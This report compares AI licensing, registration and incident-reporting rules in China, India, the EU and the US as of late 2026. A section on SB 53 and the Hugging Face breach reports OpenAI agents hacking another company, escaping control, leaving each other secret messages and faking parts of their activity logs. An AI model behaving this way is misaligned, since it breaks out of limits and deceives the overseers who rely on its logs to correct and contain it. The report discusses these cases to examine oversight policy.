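| Published weights | None for publication; hosts of public services in China must file | Automatic license |
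| Online access for foreign users | None | Do not apply |
| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | None | License |

One part of the plan is already in force. Since October 16, companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including licensing a model for use abroad. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that this temporary registration is separate from the proposed license.

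The distinction between registration and approval soon became less clear in practice. On October 22, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for publishing their models and authorizing use abroad. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* described this as state approval. The new license requirement was still a draft, so it is unclear whether officials had made a decision or simply accepted a form. Companies may wait for an answer in either case, as they learned to do with AI filings.

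### India's two-week permission rule

India tried to require permission much more abruptly. On March 1, 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory in which it told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

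The advisory did not define an under-tested model, and almost any generative AI model could count as unreliable. It also gave no application form, test, approval criteria or deadline for an answer. Startups objected, and within days a minister said the demand applied only to large platforms, although the advisory made no such exception. It was also doubtful whether the ministry could create such a duty through an advisory. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking providers to label unreliable models instead.

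A developer that wanted to obey the first advisory could not have known what to submit or when it could launch. The government had not announced a method for telling a safe model from a dangerous one, so even a completed application would have given officials little basis for a decision.

China also began testing models before it had published a full procedure. But the CAC already had a filing portal and provincial offices that could examine a service, and companies had good reason to expect a takedown if they didn't file, so they waited even though they couldn't be sure what the examiners would ask. India's ministry had only announced a requirement. It withdrew that requirement two weeks later, and the replacement didn't give it a list of models or any test results.

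## Self-assessment and registration in the EU AI Act, and what the 2026 simplification changed

Under the European Union's AI Act, the makers of most AI systems check their own products against the law and go ahead without waiting for approval, whereas in China a company waits for officials to accept its filing. The Act therefore relies mainly on certification, usually by the makers themselves. National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, can later demand documents, order changes or take a system off the market.

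An authority that does not approve systems in advance learns about them from the maker's records and registrations, or from complaints. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify compliance. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems before they began to apply and shortened some of the forms.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. The classification rule appears in the European Commission's *Article 6*. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside examination before sale under EU safety law, as many medical devices must. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and migration.

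Suppose a company makes software that compares CVs with a job description and gives each applicant a score. Annex III includes recruitment, so the company has to decide whether the list covers its tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a tool as high-risk if recruiters use its scores or rankings as a main input, even if the recruiters can override them, because adding a human reviewer doesn't change what the tool is for.

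Article 6(3) lets a company exempt a tool that falls within Annex III but does not materially influence decisions. The tool must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human judgment unless a person properly reviews the case.
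- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

Under the Commission's interpretation, a system qualifies for the exemption if it meets one of the conditions, and the company doesn't have to show separately that no serious risk remains. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because the exemption takes systems out of rules that protect fundamental rights.

A tool that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their job performance, so the scoring tool is almost certainly high-risk. A simpler tool that converts CVs to one file format and sorts degrees into standard categories could qualify as preparatory.

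Small differences in design can decide whether a system is high-risk. A program that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen can be exempt, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself. A developer also can't escape the rules by splitting a scoring system into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission would assess them together.

The Act required guidelines on these questions by February 2, 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, in May. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

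### Checking the system and registering it

If the company accepts that its scoring tool is high-risk, it has to manage the known risks, check its training data for errors and bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It then carries out the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require an approved outside examiner, which the Act calls a notified body. Even for those uses, the provider may do the assessment itself if it fully follows official technical standards. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, with the AI requirements added.

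The company must also enter its tool in an EU database before selling it. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires each entry to include the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration and the instructions for use. No official has to accept the entry. The public can read most of the database, but not the entries for police and migration systems.

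A company that exempts its tool has less to do. It must write down its reasons before the tool goes on sale, give them to a national authority on request, and file a shorter entry in the same database. If an authority disagrees with the exemption, it can use the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 80* to reclassify the tool and order the company to comply. Under this procedure, the company faces a fine only if it misses the authority's deadline or misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

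### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish their weights under an open license are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

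The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US FRONTIER Act. The largest training runs behind the Chinese models released by October 2026 would have exceeded the EU threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan training runs of this size well in advance, so the notice should usually arrive before training ends. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

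The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires the developer to get permission, so it could release the model within days of finishing training, without an answer from the Commission.

The Commission can act afterwards, using enforcement powers over these models that began on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can ask the developer to restrict or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

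The omnibus kept these duties unchanged and altered only how the Commission approves the codes of practice that developers can use to show compliance. The Commission now publishes an assessment of a code and no longer needs a formal legal act to approve it.

### The new dates

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Disagreement over AI in regulated products delayed the negotiations, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the law on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*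 (2026). The Official Journal published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started.

Those rules now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The start date for the rules on AI in regulated products moves from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Commission had wanted each set to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the Council instead made the dates fixed.

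The delay postpones the classification rule as well as the technical requirements, so until December 2027 no company has to decide whether its system is high-risk or record its reasons. The authorities' power to reclassify a system kept its original starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives as August 2, 2026. But officials can probably do little with this power until the classification rule they would have to apply takes effect.

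### The CV-screening company under both calendars

If the company first sells its scoring tool on October 1, 2026, the original calendar would have required it to finish its conformity assessment and register before that day. A national authority could have looked up the tool and demanded the test results. Employers would have had to tell applicants that they were using a high-risk system. Under the new calendar, none of this applies when the tool goes on sale.

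It may never apply to this version of the tool. High-risk systems on the market before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the regulation, one lawful sale before the cutoff covers all later copies of the same type and model, so the company could still sell its 2026 version to new private employers in 2035. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

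| First sale of the tool | Original calendar | New calendar |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Exempt until a significant design change | Exempt until a significant design change |
| October 2026 | Full compliance before sale | Exempt until a significant design change |
| November 2027 | Full compliance before sale | Exempt until a significant design change |
| January 2028 | Full compliance before sale | Full compliance before sale |

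The original Act also exempted older systems, but the omnibus moved the cutoff 16 months later, to December 2, 2027. Systems launched during this temporary delay get a lasting exemption unless they change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the cutoff and to avoid large changes afterwards, including improvements. Software makers revise their products often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years, although the company itself first judges whether a change is significant.

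Data protection authorities can still investigate how the tool handles CVs, and EU equality law still covers hiring. The omnibus also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, under strict conditions if they need it to find and correct bias. The company can do this now, but the duty to look for bias starts only in December 2027. Until then, an applicant who suspects discrimination may have to argue it without the test records that the Act would have made the company keep.

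### Missing standards, and whether they justified the delay

Supporters of the delay argued that companies lacked the means to comply. The Act states many requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply. But the standards and the Commission's guidelines were late. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) adds that some governments had not yet designated the authorities that would enforce the rules.

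A large company can pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" means, while a small one may spend too much on the wrong precautions or leave the market. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted standards and official guidance to come before the rules. The problem was worse for makers of biometric systems, who must have a notified body examine their product if there are no standards. Governments had also been slow to designate these bodies, so some makers might not have found one.

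NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for a delay. The case for delay is strong for the technical requirements but much weaker for classification and registration. Without a standard, the CV-screening company may not know how accurate its tool must be, but it can still write down what the tool does, compare that with Annex III and fill in a form. The EU could have started classification and registration on time and postponed the rest. Some companies would have misclassified their systems because the final guidelines weren't ready, but authorities would have had a list to start from 16 months earlier.

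With fixed dates, companies at least know when they need to be ready, but the standards could still be late. If they are late again in 2027, companies can make the same argument for another delay and cite the earlier one as precedent.

### Registration of self-exempted systems

The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to document their reasons and give them to national authorities on request. Telecom industry associations supported the change. The EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organization BEUC, a European doctors' association and many civil society groups opposed it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that broadly supported the rest of the proposal, also opposed the change because it thought a company's decision to exempt its own system should not stay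 inside the company.

Critics worried that nobody would notice a wrong exemption. A provider that accepts the high-risk label must sign a declaration and publish a detailed entry. If a provider wrongly exempts itself, the database entry is the only trace it has to leave outside its own files. An authority can demand the internal assessment only if it knows the system exists. Complaints are an unreliable substitute for the entry, since rejected job applicants rarely know what software the employer used. Article 80 also points authorities to the database when they choose which systems to check.

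Abolishing registration would have saved companies very little. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the whole proposal would save up to 429.5 million euros a year. Of this, 222.75 million would come from dropping companies' duty to train staff in AI, up to 204 million from the later dates and 2.5 million from relief for mid-sized firms. If these figures belong to the same total, everything else in the proposal, including the end of registration, would have saved about 250,000 euros a year across the EU. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

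Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register, which the text in the Official Journal calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but cut two of the nine items in the entry. A provider must name itself and its system, describe the system's purpose, state which condition for exemption it relies on, and report whether the system is still on the market. It no longer has to give "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption (as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*) or list the member states where the system is available.

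Authorities can still get the reasons, but only by requesting each full assessment individually. Suppose, for illustration, that the database lists 1,000 exempted hiring tools, 100 of them wrongly, and officials have time to examine 50 files a year. If they choose at random, they will find about five wrong exemptions. If summaries let them first set aside half of the 900 correct exemptions, they would find about nine. Even an unchecked summary can therefore help an authority with few staff. The list of countries is also gone, so an Irish official can no longer tell from an entry whether a tool is on sale in Ireland.

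The public loses more, because journalists, researchers and trade unions can read the database but have no right under this procedure to demand the full assessment. They will see that a company calls its tool preparatory, but won't see its reasons.

The delay also limits what the database will contain. Providers must register a self-exempted system before they put it on the market, but the exemption rule does not apply until December 2027. Tools that go on sale before then may never appear in the database, even if their makers would have been wrong to exempt them.

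### AI in machines and other products

The omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. The original Act counted any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone.

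A lift might have two AI programs, one that sends the cabin to busy floors and one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. The door program is a safety component. The dispatching program normally isn't, but it is one if a fault in it could move the cabin while the doors are open. The clause about failure therefore keeps much of the old definition. The high-risk rules also exclude a product that needs an outside examination only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of radio spectrum.

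The maker applies this definition itself, and the EU database does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it belongs to a regulated product. If a maker wrongly decides that a component has nothing to do with safety, an authority may discover the mistake only when it inspects the product or after an accident.

The rules for machinery changed more. Under the original Act, the maker of a factory robot with an AI safety system would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

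If the Commission finishes this work on time and in full, makers will have one set of rules and authorities will lose little. If it is late, authorities could have no specific AI requirements to enforce for AI-controlled machines. The regulation's list of what the Commission must carry over includes risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It leaves out the AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to supervise them, though workplace safety law may cover some of these duties.

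A more limited change could follow for other products. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must identify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the overlapping AI requirements. Requiring equal protection is a real safeguard, but the Commission will judge whether a product law provides it.

### Staff training, mid-sized firms and equality bodies

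The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty on governments to promote it. The adopted law keeps a weaker duty for companies, so the savings will probably be smaller than the estimated 222.75 million euros. The omnibus also extends some of the relief for small businesses to "small mid-caps", somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Effect on oversight |
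|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Companies must do their best to ensure that staff know enough about AI | Companies must take measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | An authority can ask what the company did, but can't require a given level of knowledge |
| Technical documentation | Small businesses may use a simplified form | Small mid-caps may use it too | Authorities start with less detail about more systems |
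| Quality management | Microenterprises may simplify parts of it | All small and medium-sized businesses may, unless they have partner or linked companies | Inspectors find fewer written procedures in more companies |
| Most fines for small mid-caps | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The same limits, whichever is lower | With a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum falls from 15 million to 3 million |
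| Equality bodies and other rights authorities | They can demand AI Act documents from a company directly | They must go through the market surveillance authority | They may get evidence later, though powers under other laws remain |

Under the last change, an equality body that suspects that the CV-screening company's scores disadvantage women would have to ask another authority to obtain the file. That authority must respond without undue delay, but the law doesn't specify a number of days.

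### More power for the AI Office

The omnibus adds to oversight in some respects. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

The 2026 simplification expands the range of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the original Act, the Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Its authority is now exclusive, and it also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Other authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public functions.

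If the CV-screening company builds its tool on a model it buys from OpenAI, its national authority still supervises the tool. The AI Office would supervise such a tool if OpenAI itself sold it. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, order access to a system and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For AI built into widely used services, one specialized office may be better able to investigate than 27 national authorities of varying skill.

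One of the AI Office's new tasks comes close to licensing. If a high-risk system under its supervision needs an outside assessment, the Office is responsible for testing it before it goes on the market. Because regulated products mostly stay with other authorities, this will apply mainly to biometric systems. The Commission must delegate this testing to notified bodies, so it will seldom examine a system itself.

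National authorities can no longer act alone against the systems the AI Office supervises. An authority that suspects a violation can send the office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. How quickly it acts will depend on its staff, but the law calls only for "adequate resources" and doesn't specify a budget or number of inspectors.

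## Duties to report without asking permission: US federal reporting, state laws and the 2026 accord

In the United States, the main alternative to a license is a duty to report, which lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that officials may lock in bad rules if they regulate early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Reporting is appealing because it gives them evidence in the meantime. It protects the public only if the duty covers the events that matter and someone can act on the reports.

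### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, created the first federal duty to report on frontier models. It applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. CSIS traces the compute thresholds in later state bills to this order.

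The order also required reports from owners of large computing clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data center with very fast connections between them and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

A developer had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of their machines. Because the duty began at the planning stage, officials could learn about a model even if it was never released. The order did not require developers to report accidents as such, although a test in which a model escaped might have counted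 as a red-team result.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. Critics thought the law was poorly suited to supervising commercial software, but no court ruled on the question. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun collecting the information.

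That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. Since then, no general federal rule has entitled the government to know about a planned training run, see a developer's safety tests or learn how it guards its weights. CAISI's testing agreements with developers provide some of this information, and testing a model directly can reveal more than reading the developer's summary. But a company can decline to sign, and the agreements mainly concern models approaching release. The clearest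 oversight gap is at the planning stage, because officials no longer have a right to know who is about to train a very large model and where.

### California's SB 53

The states have since filled some of this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

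California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased weights and handling of internal use, among other things. If the company makes an important change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because the company sets the thresholds itself, it can make the framework easier to follow by keeping it vague.

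Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. A company that finishes a model on Monday and releases it on Friday could post the report on Friday morning.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that Cal OES will start publishing summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received.

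The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

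Late amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just large enough to face the heavier duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026. It removed the ban and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, brought the act close to SB 53.

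RAISE still differs from SB 53. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must register themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. CSIS notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most similar laws, so New York may find it harder to learn of incidents that companies conceal.

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A guide from the software distributor Carahsoft says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. Like the ordinary audits in the FRONTIER Act, these audits check only whether a developer follows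 its own framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Published documents | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Largely the same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
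| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people |
| Registration or audit | Neither | Registration with a state office | Annual outside audit |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to refuse a release | None | None | None |

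AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also give a company's promises some legal force. Before 2026, a developer could publish a safety framework and ignore it. In California, a large developer that does so now risks a penalty if officials find out.

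California has also begun to regulate auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), two laws signed in September 2026 require the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits from that date. The laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported the laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

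### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard in place of state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. By April 2026 two attempts to override these laws through legislation had failed, according to Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. In March 2026 the White House issued recommendations for Congress, including a law to preempt state laws.

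An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or get Congress to override it. The threat to funding may still influence state legislators, but it didn't stop Illinois from passing SB 315 five months after the order.

The burden of complying with separate frontier-model laws is small so far, because the three laws are similar and apply to few companies, though companies can reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier provisions of a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely match the three laws. If Congress enacted the same duties nationally and gave an agency the power to enforce them, the public would lose little, and the reports could go to a better-equipped recipient.

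If the state laws ended and nothing replaced them, the greatest loss would probably be California's quarterly summaries on internal use, since no federal rule requires them. Governments would also lose the right to incident reports, and the Illinois audits might never begin. Developers would probably keep publishing safety frameworks, as the major ones did before any law required it, but could weaken them without explaining why. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

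### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House reached a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four parts. Companies should monitor what their models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

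At a meeting on December 3, the companies and the administration set the first deadlines, according to CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

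The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a test method, so each company can choose its own auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work.

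The accord has no penalties, so the government has no new power to fine a company that misses the December deadline. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord could still improve safety. It covers training as well as release, and all six companies can start at once, whereas the Illinois audits begin in 2028. A board that receives an auditor's warning may act on it, if only because ignoring it would look bad in a later lawsuit. But none of the accord's four parts requires a company to publish the auditor's reports or send them to the government. The companies are mostly promising to supervise themselves better, so the accord can't replace the reporting that the state laws require.

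### What reporting missed in the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The breach became public because Hugging Face detected it independently and announced it on July 16, not because of the law. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests days later.

On August 10, a Cal OES official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, and nobody has reported damage close to the $1 billion that would make the hack catastrophic under California law.

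The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. In late August, after the official had spoken, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

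The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than from the reporting duty, but the company controlled what outsiders could examine. It limited METR and Redwood's review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

California learned the most by using its power to investigate. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then it had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures count the same kind of event,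 the public had heard about roughly a third of them.

No court has tested these allegations, and the 80 losses of control were not necessarily 80 successful attacks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state learned of the incidents only after a scandal. That scandal began because the victim happened to be good at detecting intruders, and a less capable victim might never have noticed.

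Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that California defined incidents too narrowly. OpenAI now agrees that the law needs strengthening and has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for signs that they could break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended covering more kinds of incident and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

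For this breach, the wider definition would have mattered more than the shorter deadline. Even if OpenAI first noticed the irregular activity on May 31, a 15-day deadline would have expired on June 15. Hugging Face's records of the attack begin on July 9, more than three weeks later. A report in June could have prompted officials to ask what OpenAI was doing about its test environment, but SB 53 gives them no power to halt the tests.

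The panel's other proposals go beyond disclosure. The state would license auditors, and might assign them to companies so that developers no longer choose their own. It could also limit the use of AI to design new AI and order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers with the legislature, which returns on December 7.

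A later episode in the complaint shows why reporting isn't enough in some emergencies. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before staff intervened. A report due within 48 hours would come far too late in such a case, and a state shutdown order probably would too. The panel's proposal that developers demonstrate they can shut down their own models would help more. The state's power to order a shutdown would be more useful against a company that knew about a danger and kept going.

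## Permits for data centers and export licenses for chips

A data center is harder to hide than a training run. A large one may draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as much as a city, and a company needs approval from several authorities to build it and connect it to power and water. Sending the chips abroad may also require an export license. Officials can refuse these permits and licenses, whereas no US statute lets an agency refuse the release of a model. But this authority helps with AI safety only if officials may consider the models as well as the building.

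### What each permit examines

A large US data center may need approval from all of the following.

| Requirement | Who decides | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) | The federal agency whose land, permit or money the project needs | Likely effects on the environment, after hearing the public |
| Air permit | A state or local agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Pollution from gas turbines and backup generators |
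| Water permits | The Army Corps of Engineers and state agencies | Filled wetlands and streams, and runoff from construction |
| Grid connection | The utility or regional grid operator | Whether the grid can carry the load, and who pays for upgrades |
| Zoning | The city or county | Land use, noise and effects on neighbors |

Many projects avoid some of these checks. A data center on private land may involve no federal decision and so need no NEPA review. Willson (2026), in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reports that a court ruling narrowing the Clean Water Act has let new data centers get through federal permitting quickly.

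None of the listed officials examines the models, and critics of data centers have mostly not asked them to. A draft bill from Senator Markey's office would require a review of a project's effects on water, noise, light, energy costs, wildlife, the local economy and jobs, all of which concern the building and its surroundings.

The permits incidentally produce some information useful for safety oversight. A request for a grid connection shows where a large cluster will be and how much power it will draw, which is part of what the 2023 federal reporting requirement covered. But a utility usually can't tell whether the chips will train a new model or run an existing one, and the records are scattered among hundreds of utilities and local governments.

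### The conditions in Executive Order 14141

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), was the clearest US attempt to connect the two subjects. President Biden issued it on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could lease federal land for a "frontier AI data center", defined as one that could develop a model roughly at or above the state of the art.

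Companies would compete for the sites. The winners would get land and priority treatment for their federal permits, with the goal of issuing every permit needed for construction by the end of 2025. In return, the departments were to put several conditions on AI models into the leases:

- The company would follow security standards for everything at the site, including model weights. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would help choose the standards.
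- It would sign an agreement with the institute to cooperate on evaluating models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site" for national security and other significant risks.
- It would take part in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security.
- It would report who had invested in the data center and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds.

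Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and how they would secure it. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations, with penalties, to protect the computing hardware on its sites. The Energy Department was to impose the same requirements on its own sites as far as the law allowed.

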